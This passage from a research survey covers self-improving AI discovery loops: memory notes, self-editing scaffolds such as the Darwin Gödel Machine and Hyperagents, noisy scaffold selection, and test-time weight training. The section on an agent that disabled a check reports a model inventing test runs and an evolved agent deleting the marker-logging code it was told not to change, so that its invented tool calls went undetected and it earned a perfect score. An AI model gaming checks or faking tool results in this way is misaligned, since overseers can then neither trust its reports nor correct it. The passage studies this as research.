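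Smith preregistered the experiment's main comparisons. Each condition had ten runs, which Smith compared after each run had tested 15 candidates. All runs used the same model (GLM-4.7), 15 test datasets, starting program and validation code. Smith changed only the instructions and the files around the agent, but token use also varied.

| Condition | Average score after 15 candidates |
|---|---|
| Full version | 0.794 |
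| No predictions | 0.843 |
| No notes on causes | 0.849 |
| No comparison of predictions with results | 0.854 |
| None of these records | 0.846 |
| Minimal prompt with the last attempt | 0.890 |
| Best of 15 independent samples | 0.846 |

The full version scored lower than independent sampling and used 111 million tokens per run, compared with 15 million for independent sampling and 7 million for the minimal prompt. Keeping predictions did not make the agent better at predicting. Scores fell within the predicted range only 32 to 61% of the time, depending on the condition, and this rate did not improve during a run.

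The experiment provides no evidence that any of these records raised the score, but it does not prove that they lowered it. Removing a single kind of record raised the score by 0.05 to 0.06, which is smaller than the difference of about 0.063 that the study could reliably detect with ten runs per condition. Smith had expected the full version to do at least as well as the others and reports the reversal as a post hoc finding.

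The minimal prompt's lead over the full version was large enough to detect, but it disappeared on a held-out test of 53 datasets that the loops had not used to select candidates. On that test, the best program from the minimal prompt scored 0.874, compared with 0.877 for the full version and 0.876 for independent sampling. The study also covers only one task and one model.

These results are compatible with LabBook's. Agents in Smith's experiment that kept no notes on causes could still consult a history file, and LabBook performed only slightly worse when it kept retrieval but not notes. Agents also have less to remember over fifteen rounds than over the hundreds in many discovery runs.

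### How one false note can mislead a run

Suppose the best circle packing so far is the improved grid, which scores 2.5546. In round 8, the model tries a better method, a program that optimizes all 26 circles together instead of rearranging ten in one corner. But the code has a sign error in the constraint that keeps circles apart, so some of them overlap and the program scores zero. The model adds the note "Optimizing all circles together fails." With the sign corrected, the same program would have scored above 2.6.

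Without the note, a model that proposes this method in one round out of ten would almost certainly try it again within 50 rounds. If the note reduces that rate to one round in a hundred, the chance falls to about 39%. Later versions of the notes may also repeat the claim until it looks well established.

The table gives the likely outcome under each design. These are inferences from how the systems work, not experimental results.

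| Memory | What happens after round 8 |
|---|---|
| Archived programs only | There is no false note. The failed program rarely becomes a parent, but the model can propose the method again. |
| Notes without a record | The note stays in the prompt, and the agent cannot check it. |
| LabBook | The agent can open round 8, find the sign error and correct the note, but only if it decides to look. |
| ASI-Evolve | The analyzer reads the code and logs before it writes its report, so it may catch the error. The knowledge store also recommends this kind of optimization. |
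| PACEvolve | One failed experiment does not rule out the whole idea. If the loop later drops the idea, the permanent list can block new attempts. |
| Last attempt only | The failure disappears from the prompt after one round. |

A LabBook run gives an example of a better note. The task was a version of the Heilbronn problem with 13 points, scored by the area of the smallest triangle formed by any three points, as a share of the region all the points span. In round 5, a program crashed because it supplied nine limits for ten parameters. The agent recorded that the crash was an implementation bug and that the idea was still untested. The next program fixed the bug and raised the best score from 0.883 to 0.894.

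In the circle example, a note such as "failed once in round 8 because circles overlapped, not retested" would serve the same purpose. A scaffold could require every negative note to cite a round and give a cause, and require a second failure before the agent rules out a method. The second test takes one round, which is usually a small loss compared with going without a good method for the rest of the run.

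### What a supervisor can learn from the notes

A supervisor can read two kilobytes of notes in a couple of minutes, see what the agent claims to have tried, and correct a false entry before the next round. A record several hundred times as long can't be read that quickly. Test-time training instead stores experience in the weights, where nobody can read or delete individual lessons.

The notes may not be the reason the model makes a particular proposal, because it also responds to the task description, the code in the prompt and what it learned in training. In the LabBook run with 13 points, the notes after round 50 listed a form of basin hopping as ruled out. Basin hopping repeatedly disturbs a solution at random and then improves the result locally. In round 77, the agent set a new best score with a program that included basin hopping. The agent may have revised the note in the meantime,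 tried a different form of the technique, or not followed its own conclusion.

Tracing ideas back to stored text has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues attributed 51.7% of the neural network designs from 1,773 rounds to the knowledge store, 38.2% to the run's own experience and 10.1% to new ideas. But the store summarizes published papers, and the model may have learned the same ideas from those papers in training, so it could have produced a design that matches an entry without using that entry.

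A more direct test is to delete or reverse one note, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and ask the model for many proposals with each version. If the proposals stay the same, the note was not influencing them. The test has to compare the proposed programs as well as their scores. Smith found, for example, that requiring agents to compare predictions with results changed what they edited but did not improve their scores.

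## Letting the agent rewrite its own scaffold

LabBook's agent can rewrite its notes, but it cannot change the code that builds its prompt and limits how many queries it can make. Some loops search for better versions of that code. The model's weights θ stay frozen, and each candidate is a new version of the scaffold Σ.

Rewritten scaffolds take a lot of computation to test. Scoring a circle packing takes a quick geometric calculation, but scoring a scaffold means running the whole agent on dozens of tasks and counting how many it completes. Language models also answer differently from one attempt to the next, so the same scaffold can get a different score each time.

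### What became editable

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier systems of this kind. In the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), a program uses a model to improve solutions to other tasks. STOP also improves this program, scoring each version by the quality of the solutions it produces. In Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), one agent, which never changes, designs other agents, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to design better ones. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), the same agent solves programming tasks and edits its own code.

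| System | What the loop can change | What stays fixed, besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | The program that makes improvements | The tasks and the scoring |
| ADAS | The designs of other agents | The agent that writes the designs |
| SICA | The agent's own code | The rule that picks which version to edit |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code | Diagnosis, parent selection and tests |
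| Hyperagents | The agent's own code, including how it makes edits | Parent selection and tests |

Most of this work uses coding agents because editing a scaffold is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at editing itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on this assumption. It keeps the original Gödel machine's goal of rewriting itself, but tests rewrites on a benchmark instead of requiring a proof that they are improvements.

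### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The first agent is deliberately simple. It has a frozen model and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing and editing files. The second tool can edit a file only by replacing all of it. The loop then runs for 80 rounds, each with five steps.

1. **Select a parent.** Every agent in the archive without a perfect score gets the weight

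   wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

   where αᵢ is the share of tasks it solved and nᵢ is the number of its children that can still edit code. The chance of selection is proportional to the weight.
2. **Diagnose a failure.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, its attempted solution and the hidden tests that rejected it. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request.
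3. **Edit.** The parent implements the request in its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. **Test.** The new agent tries 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, it tries 50 more. On one of the two benchmarks, the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
5. **Archive.** The loop keeps every agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The weight has the same form as ShinkaEvolve's, but with a fixed midpoint of 0.5 instead of the median score. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has five working children gets a weight of 0.083. One that solves 40% and has one working child gets 0.134, so the loop is more likely to pick it. An agent that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047, more than half the weight of the first agent.

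Because o1's input includes the hidden tests, its suggested changes could hard-code the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

### What the edits achieved

On SWE-bench, which contains real problems from Python projects, the share of tasks the agent solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which contains exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark.

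Many of the successful edits were ordinary engineering. Some let the agent view selected lines of a file and replace a specific passage instead of the whole file. Others had it make several attempts at a task and ask a model to choose the best. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their own parents, so a loop that rejected every lower-scoring version would have discarded that lineage.

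Zhang and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the system.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

In the third row, the agent that makes the edits stays fixed, which tests how much self-improvement matters. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, almost two-thirds of the full system's 30. A fixed editor with a good archive therefore accounts for most of the improvement, and self-editing accounts for at most the remaining 11 points.

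The version that scored 11 points higher was also more expensive. Its full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 for the version with a fixed editor. Both versions ran for the same number of rounds but not on the same budget, although progress with the fixed editor had already slowed. The full system averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there is repeatable. Zhang and colleagues do not report repeat runs of the reduced versions.

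### Does a better scaffold help other models?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the evolved scaffolds compensated for the weaknesses of one model or contained improvements that any model could use. They ran the best evolved agents with other models, and also ran each agent on the benchmark it had not evolved on.

| Evolved on | Tested on | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
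| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent that evolved on SWE-bench did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that had evolved there. The Polyglot agent added only about three solved tasks out of 225 when used with the two Claude models. It had evolved with o3-mini, which started at 14.2%, so many of its edits may have corrected problems that the Claude models did not have.

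### An agent that disabled a check

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the loop to correct a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In long sessions, the model sometimes wrote what looked like a test command and its passing results without running anything.

To detect invented tool calls, the scaffold added special markers to its log whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the evaluator counted that as an invented call. Agents could score up to 2 points, and the loop ran for 150 rounds.

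One agent reached 1.67 with real improvements, such as removing invented tool use from the output. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that logged the markers, despite being told not to change them, so the evaluator could not detect invented tool calls, though the model could still make them.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the checking functions. The loop had hidden those functions, but that was not enough because the evaluator relied on a log that the agent's code produced. A loop that evolves circle packings can keep all its measurements outside the candidate, but when the candidate is the scaffold, the agent can edit any measurement that the scaffold makes of itself.

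### Hyperagents: editing the way edits are made

The Darwin Gödel Machine never changes its diagnosis step, which its developers wrote for coding. Outside coding, getting better at the task may not make an agent better at editing itself. For example, an agent that learns to write better poetry does not become better at changing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines a task agent and a meta agent in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits the program, including its own instructions and code. The initial task agent makes a single model call. The meta agent is told where to find the code and past results and how many rounds are left, and it may change anything in the code. The loop still chooses parents and runs tests by fixed rules.

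They tested this on Polyglot and on two tasks outside coding. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. In robot reward design, it writes the scoring function that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The search uses a walking task, and the held-out test is to write a function that makes the robot raise its body as high as possible. The table gives medians of five runs on the full Polyglot benchmark and on held-out tests for the other two tasks. The last column gives results for the Darwin Gödel Machine, with a diagnosis step rewritten by hand for the two non-coding tasks.

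| Task | First agent | Hyperagents (95% interval) | Fixed meta agent | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot | 0.084 | 0.267 (0.231–0.280) | – | 0.307 |
| Paper review | 0.0 | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.0 | 0.590 |
| Robot reward design | 0.060 | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) | 0.213 | 0.348 |

The agent's paper-review score rose from 0.0 to 0.710, but this increase overstates what it learned about papers, because the first agent scored zero for answering in the wrong format. Random accept-or-reject answers in the right format would score about 0.5. An existing hand-written reviewer scored 0.630.

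Hyperagents did better than the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine on both tasks outside coding, but neither difference was statistically significant. The result is still useful because Hyperagents did at least as well without a person rewriting the diagnosis step for each task.

The meta agents also built tools for themselves. One wrote a performance tracker that compares recent scores with older ones, and a memory of what earlier versions had done. In one entry, the agent proposed combining version 55, which was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, with version 64, which was better balanced. According to a later entry, the next attempt overcorrected and accepted 94% of papers. LabBook and PACEvolve also use such memories, but people designed them by hand.

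### Huxley, Mendel and Red Queen

Three successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine each change a different part of the loop. The Huxley Gödel Machine changes how it picks a parent. A strong agent may produce poor descendants, so the Huxley machine judges an agent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the rule. For each agent, the loop draws a random number from the distribution

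Beta(κ(1 + s), κ(1 + f))

where s and f are the numbers of tasks that the clade has solved and failed, and κ sets how much the draws vary. The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent.

Suppose agent A solved 6 of its 10 tasks, but its descendants solved 10 of 50. A's clade therefore has 16 successes and 44 failures, and A's draws average 17/62, or 0.27. Agent B solved 4 of 10, but its descendants solved 30 of 50, so its draws average 35/62, or 0.56. The loop will usually edit B, even though A itself solved more tasks.

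The Huxley machine also treats testing and editing as separate choices. It creates a new agent only when the archive is small relative to the number of tests so far, and otherwise tests an existing agent on one more task. This avoids running a full set of tests on a clearly weak agent.

The Mendel Gödel Machine keeps these rules but changes the evidence used to make each edit. Earlier systems show the editor one failed attempt at one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show it the same agent's attempts at two different tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task. If an agent fails both tasks for the same reason, the editor has fewer possible causes to consider. If one agent fails a task and another succeeds, the difference between their attempts may point to the fault.

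Liu and colleagues prove that such comparisons make a successful repair more likely, but the proof assumes that the comparisons are sound, for example that two failures share a defect. In practice, the failures can have unrelated causes. The Mendel machine raised the Polyglot score of an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%, and the same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the comparisons contributed.

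The evaluator can also change. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) evolved both the agents that produce work and the agents that judge it. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, they added an evolving code reviewer whose grades helped guide the search. The resulting agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for the version with a fixed evaluator.

When an evaluator changes during a run, scores from different stages are hard to compare, so an outside measure is important. DeepSWE provides one because the held-out tasks do not depend on the evolving reviewer. The evidence is weaker for scientific writing, where a panel of AI judges decided acceptance. Iacob and colleagues report acceptance rates 1.78 to 1.86 times the baseline's, and they addressed one likely bias by selecting reviewers that were equally strict with human and AI work.

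### Improving without task scores

ELITE, a method that Ren and colleagues published in November 2026, uses no task scores in the loop. Its model implements several changes, each in its own copy of the same parent agent, and merges those that fit together. If the merged agent fails basic tests of its tool calls and main program flow, the loop keeps the parent.

Ren and colleagues compared the final agents on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The first agent solved 60.0%.

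| Method | Final score | Time relative to ELITE |
|---|---|---|
| ELITE | 85.6% | 1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 86.7% | 8.8 |
| Huxley Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 3.2 |

Each task is worth 1.7 points, so ELITE scored within two tasks of both systems it was compared with. It saved time because its loop never ran candidate agents on benchmark tasks.

This result may mean that the model's training already covers what makes a good coding agent, and that task scores add little. If so, ELITE should do worse on tasks where nobody has published good agent designs. The method also risks keeping edits that pass the basic tests but make the agent worse at its work, because nothing in the loop would show the decline.

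### How noisy tests pick the wrong scaffold

In loops that do use scores, a lucky score can look like an improvement. Gideoni and colleagues compared ADAS, ShinkaEvolve and independent sampling as ways to design scaffolds for competition mathematics. Each scaffold could call a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, up to ten times per question.

The searches scored scaffolds on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, running each question three times. The researchers then tested the winning scaffolds on the 2025 questions. They also tested a scaffold that required no search, a majority vote, which takes the most common of the model's five or ten answers to each question.

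All three searches lost more than 10% accuracy between the two sets, while majority voting lost about 5%. On the 2025 questions, every scaffold from the searches did worse than majority voting. The 2025 questions were probably harder, but that affected every method, so the extra loss comes from the way the searches selected scaffolds.

The size of this selection error can be estimated from figures in the paper. For a five-vote scaffold on the 2025 questions, Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard deviation of the score to 0.5 points takes more than 60 repetitions per question. Noise shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so with three repetitions it is at least

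0.5 × √(60 / 3) ≈ 2.2 points.

Now suppose a search tests 50 scaffolds that are all equally good. If the noise follows a bell curve, the highest of 50 scores is on average about 2.25 standard deviations too high:

2.25 × 2.2 ≈ 5 points.

The highest-scoring of the 50 scaffolds appears 5 points better than it is, and that lead disappears on a fresh test. A real improvement can also go unnoticed, since a scaffold that was truly 3 points better than the other 49 would get the highest score only about one time in five.

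Without retests, the search had selected scaffolds that scored well by luck. More testing reduces the error, but testing every scaffold 60 times would cost over 20 times as much as testing it three times. Gideoni and colleagues instead recommend running extra tests only on the most promising scaffolds, such as the top 20%. They also compared scaffolds by how often each one beat the others, rather than by average score alone. With both changes, independent sampling found a scaffold that did about as well as a ten-vote majority on the 2025 questions.

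The Darwin Gödel Machine retests its strongest SWE-bench agents on more tasks, but its Polyglot search tested agents on only a small set. The scores suggest that selecting agents on this set somewhat overstated their improvement. The first agent scored 14.0% on the search tasks and 14.2% on the full benchmark, while the evolved agent scored 38.0% and 30.7%. The gain was therefore nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark. Luck and edits that suited the search tasks could both have contributed to the difference.

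### Does improvement compound?

If a better agent also makes better edits, each improvement could make the next one easier to find. A rising score doesn't prove that this is happening, because scores can also rise when the editor stays the same, as they did in the reduced version of the Darwin Gödel Machine.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues designed a more direct test for Hyperagents. They stopped a meta agent from changing and let it make 50 new versions of a task agent for an unfamiliar task, which was to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The measure, imp@50, is the test score of the best version minus the score of the starting agent.

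| What came from an earlier run | imp@50 (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0–0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550–0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540–0.630) |

The evolved meta agents had worked only on paper review and robot rewards, yet they were much better than the original meta agent at improving a grader. This is the best evidence here that a loop can improve its own ability to make improvements. The size of the effect is less certain because the first grader, like the first paper reviewer, scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. Some of the 0.62 may come from noticing and fixing that problem.

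A stricter test would start from a grader that already works. The researchers gave an evolved meta agent a good hand-written grader, and after 200 rounds of further self-editing, the grader's accuracy on the full benchmark had risen from 0.561 to 0.601. They do not report a result for the original meta agent starting from the same grader.

Compounding also requires more than one improvement in editing skill. Suppose researchers saved the meta agent at four points in a run and measured imp@50 for each. Values of 0, 0.60, 0.62 and 0.62 would mean that its editing improved once and then leveled off, while 0, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.35 would mean that it was improving faster and faster. The published comparison includes only an original and an evolved meta agent, and two measurements cannot distinguish these patterns.

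A longer run gives some evidence of levelling off. After 200 rounds with self-editing, loops that started from evolved agents reached 0.640 on the grading task and loops that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience seems to have provided a head start that mostly disappeared as the other loops caught up. Scores near the limit of what a model can do also leave little room for a difference, so the number of rounds needed to reach a given score may be a better measure.

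These results help explain why the September 2026 survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues found no reliably accelerating improvement. In the experiments, some self-edits make later edits better, but the runs are short, the tasks stay the same and the gains tend to flatten. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

The frozen model also limits how much an agent can improve itself. A scaffold can give the model better tools, more attempts and a useful record of its mistakes, but a model with the same weights still writes every edit. Zhang, Hu and colleagues therefore suggest also letting agents rewrite the code that trains the model, but they left this for future work because training is expensive.

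## Updating the model's weights during the run

Test-time training updates the model's weights θ between rounds by training the model on the run's candidates. Unlike in ordinary training, the model only has to solve one problem, and nobody needs to use it afterwards.

### How scores change the weights

Most of these systems use reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. A typical update has four steps.

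1. The model writes a group of candidates from the same prompt, and the evaluator scores them.
2. The training code compares each score with a baseline, such as the group's average. The difference is called the candidate's advantage.
3. It adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write the candidates with a positive advantage and less likely to write the others.
4. The updated model writes the next group.

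Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[R(a)]

where a is a candidate written by a model with weights θ, and R(a) is its score. A discovery loop that can afford M candidates needs only one excellent result, so its goal is to maximize

E[max(R(a₁), …, R(a_M))]

These goals can conflict. Suppose a model writes circle-packing programs in two styles. Cautious programs always work and score 2.54. Of the ambitious programs, 99% fail and score zero, but the other 1% reach 2.636, which would be a record. An update then makes the cautious style more common.

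| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious programs | 50% | 95% |
| Average score | 1.28 | 2.41 |
| Chance that one candidate sets a record | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Chance of a record in 500 candidates | 92% | 22% |

Training for expected reward pushes the model in this direction, because a cautious program earns 2.54 on average and an ambitious one earns 0.026.

### TTT-Discover: favouring the best candidates

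Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, describe TTT-Discover, which gives the highest-scoring candidates much more influence on each update. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) writes its objective as

J(θ) = E_s[ (1/β) · log E_a[ exp(β · R(s, a)) ] ]

where s is a starting program from the archive, a is a candidate based on it, and β sets how strongly the best scores count. As β approaches zero, the inner part becomes the average score. As β grows, it approaches the highest score.

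Each candidate's influence is proportional to exp(β · R). In the example above, a typical group of 200 candidates from the original model contains 100 cautious programs, 99 failures and one record. The record's share of the total weight depends heavily on β:

| β | Share of the weight given to the record |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% |
| 50 | 55% |
| 100 | 99% |

Half of the candidates are ambitious, so an update makes ambitious candidates more common only if they receive more than half the weight. At β = 10, the model would still become more cautious.

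Yuksekgonul and colleagues found no fixed β that worked well across tasks. Large values made early training unstable, while small ones gave too little signal later, when improvements were tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting program to limit how far the weighting shifts the distribution of candidates. It also penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour. To choose starting programs, it uses a version of the PUCT rule that scores each program by the best of its children rather than by their average.

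The standard run uses the open model gpt-oss-120b and makes 50 updates. For each update, the model writes 64 candidates from each of eight starting programs. The whole run produces 25,600 candidates and costs about $500. The table compares TTT-Discover with independent sampling and OpenEvolve, all using the same model and number of candidates. The autocorrelation problems concern how a function overlaps with reversed and shifted copies of itself. The last task is to speed up an operation used in protein-structure prediction.

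| Task | Previous best | Independent sampling | OpenEvolve | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380965 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower) | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50719 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher) | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9449 | 0.9591 |
| Running time on an H100 chip (lower) | 1,371 μs | 5,390 μs | – | 1,161 μs |

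TTT-Discover beat the previous best result on three of these four tasks. Its largest gain over independent sampling was on the chip task, where its program ran more than four times as fast. On a second chip programming task, it did not significantly beat the best human entry.

OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its long prompts often left the model too little room to finish an answer. Independent sampling has neither an archive nor training, so a comparison with it cannot show how much the training contributed.

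### Combining updates with an archive

ThetaEvolve and EvoTune also train the model inside an evolutionary loop. According to Beck and colleagues, EvoTune continuously refines its model with reinforcement learning on solutions from the search. ThetaEvolve's archive combines MAP-Elites with islands. Each step draws 32 parents, generates 16 candidates from each, and uses the candidates' scores to update the weights. As the archive improves, the model trains on better programs instead of returning to the original one.

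Using Qwen3-8B, TTT-Discover beat ThetaEvolve's published scores on both autocorrelation problems. It scored 1.50525 against 1.50681 on the first, where lower is better, and 0.9472 against 0.9468 on the second, where higher is better. It used fewer candidates and a model that Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe as reportedly weaker than the variant ThetaEvolve used. ThetaEvolve reached 1.50314 on the first problem, but only by starting from a solution that AlphaEvolve had found.

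Chen and Cheng (2026), in *GAE*, point out an advantage of combining the two methods. A MAP-Elites archive discards a candidate that narrowly loses to the program in its cell, even if most of its code is good. A weight update can still learn from that candidate's score. Their system updates the model after each group of eight children from one parent, using the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

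This formula compares the children only with one another. If all eight score lower than their parent, the update still trains the model towards the least bad of them, even though the archive can keep the parent.

### Training compared with memory

Separating the effect of training from the effect of search requires running the same search without training. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve. They also tested a third version with frozen weights and added written memory.

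The memory has two parts. One holds up to 24 short guidelines for writing valid programs, and drops any that go more than 20 steps without support from recent results. The other stores ideas from edits that raised a score. The same frozen model updates both every two steps. For half the candidates, the prompt also contains instructions for applying one of the stored ideas to the parent program, or for trying a new idea if none fits.

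| Loop and model | Task | Frozen, no memory | Training | Frozen, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b | Minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| | First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.50597 | 1.50287 | 1.50275 |
| | Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9537 | 0.9591 | 0.9608 |
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B | Minimum overlap (lower) | 0.380957 | 0.380932 | 0.380927 |
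| | First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.50524 | 1.50525 | 1.50433 |
| | Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9448 | 0.9472 | 0.9492 |
| ThetaEvolve, Distill-Qwen3-8B | Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.9474 | 0.9469 | 0.9481 |
| | Third autocorrelation (lower) | 1.5193 | 1.4930 | 1.4642 |
| | Matrix determinant (higher) | 0.5711 | 0.5764 | 0.5799 |

Training beat the plain frozen loop in seven of nine comparisons, and memory beat training in all nine. The memory version of TTT-Discover with Qwen3-8B also used 83 to 85% less computation and 48 to 58% less running time than the trained version, excluding the time to test candidates.

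The results consistently favour memory, but the size of each margin is uncertain. Liu and colleagues took the training scores from the original papers instead of repeating those runs, and in the ThetaEvolve experiments they ran each frozen version with a single random seed. The papers also give different time limits for candidates in TTT-Discover's original mathematical experiments (ten minutes or 1,000 seconds). All five tasks are mathematical constructions with tests that need little compute, so the results may not apply to the chip programming task, where training had its clearest success.

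With Qwen3-8B, adding training to memory lowered the second autocorrelation score from 0.9492 to 0.9441, slightly below the plain frozen loop's score, and worsened the minimum overlap score. In this version, the model being trained also wrote the memory, so training may have made its notes less useful, but the experiment did not test this.

### When updates raised the average but not the record

Beck and colleagues tested a different way of changing weights, called evolution strategies. Each round, their method creates 32 random noise vectors, each with one number for every weight in the model. It adds each vector to the weights to make one altered model and subtracts it to make another. The 64 altered models write candidates, and the original weights then move toward the changes that scored better:

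θ ← θ + (α/σ) × Σᵢ R̃ᵢεᵢ / 64

Here εᵢ is a noise vector and σ sets its size. R̃ᵢ is the difference in score between the two models altered with εᵢ, rescaled across the 32 pairs. The learning rate α sets the size of the update. At α = 0, the altered models still write candidates, but the original weights never change.

On circle packing with gpt-oss-20b, positive learning rates raised the average score, but a learning rate of zero produced the best candidate. Ordinary sampling from the unaltered model worked better than random changes to the weights, and Hill Sampling, which builds on the best program so far, worked better still. All methods used the same number of model responses.

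Beck and colleagues also tried to adapt the updates to the goal of discovery. One version judged each altered model by the best of eight candidates, and another gave more weight to the most successful changes. On the minimum overlap problem, every version that used evolution strategies without Hill Sampling did worse than Hill Sampling. Some versions gradually produced less varied answers. Raising the sampling temperature prevented this but didn't improve the results, so the loss of variety alone doesn't explain the weak performance.

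These experiments leave the question open for reinforcement learning, which Beck and colleagues did not test. In each round, evolution strategies adjust about 20 billion weights using only 32 differences in score. Reinforcement learning methods such as TTT-Discover instead calculate how each weight affected the probability of each token in a candidate, which gives the update much more information.

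Replacing Mistral-24B with gpt-oss-20b, without any training, improved Hill Sampling's score on minimum overlap from 0.380898 to 0.380882 (lower is better). This closed most of the gap to TTT-Discover's 0.380876, which came from a much larger model.

### Training for many tasks

Some systems train a model for a whole type of work rather than for one problem. *Frontis-MA1* describes a model for machine learning engineering whose weights are trained before the search and stay frozen during it. The developers trained it to write a new program, improve one, repair one, or combine two. They first used 26,259 examples of successful programs and edits, mostly written by a stronger model, and then reinforcement learning with a weighting like TTT-Discover's.

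The developers tested it on MLE-Bench Lite, a set of 22 machine learning competitions, with 12 hours per task on one GPU. Over three runs with the same scaffold, the original Qwen3.6-35B-A3B earned a medal in 39.39% of attempts (26 of 66), and the trained model did so in 60.61% (40 of 66). On a separate scientific benchmark, the model matched the best known result on 50% of tasks before training and 70% after.

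Evaluator exploits are harder to remove from a model whose weights are updated during the run than from an archive. A program that submits shuffled sample answers can be deleted from an archive, but an update that rewards it makes the model more likely to write similar programs. The model may then exploit evaluators in other tasks too. Detected exploits receive a penalty of −0.5, which is below the zero given to a very poor program that doesn't exploit the evaluator, so the update discourages them. If the judge model misses an exploit, training can still reinforce it.

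*ScienceBuddy* (2026) combines scaffold changes with weight training in a system for scientific tasks. Written feedback on failures guides edits to the scaffold, and a score for each completed attempt guides the training. In an experiment on the scaffold alone, edited instructions raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B with fixed weights from 31.1% to 51.1%. The small model did not achieve this gain by itself, because the much stronger GPT-6 Astra diagnosed the problems and wrote the edits. The developers also used the validation questions to choose the final scaffold, which may exaggerate the improvement.

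*Harness-S* (2026) describes a system that evolves a pool of scaffolds and then keeps their code fixed while it trains the model. During training, the system repeatedly measures how useful each scaffold is, because a scaffold's usefulness changes as the model learns.

### What changes for a supervisor

A supervisor can read the lines an agent changes in its scaffold, but not a weight update, which changes a very large set of numbers. TTT-Discover leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, called a LoRA adapter, but even this is unreadable. For a single weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the rank-32 adapter it uses contains 32 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 262,144 numbers.

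A supervisor has to judge each new version of the model by its behaviour, because tests of the original may no longer describe it. A run with 50 updates produces 50 new versions. TTT-Discover's training rewards only progress on the current problem. It penalises drift from the original model, which limits change on the training prompts, but other behaviour, including refusals of harmful requests, could still change. Chen and Cheng calculate a similar measure of drift only for monitoring, so it does not limit how far the model changes. A supervisor could use such a measure to decide when to repeat the behaviour tests.

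Training a smaller model can keep part of the process readable. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a loop that trains Qwen3-8B to write guidance for a large frozen model, GLM-5.2, which writes the candidates. A supervisor can read the guidance before the large model uses it, but why the small model wrote it remains hidden in its weights.

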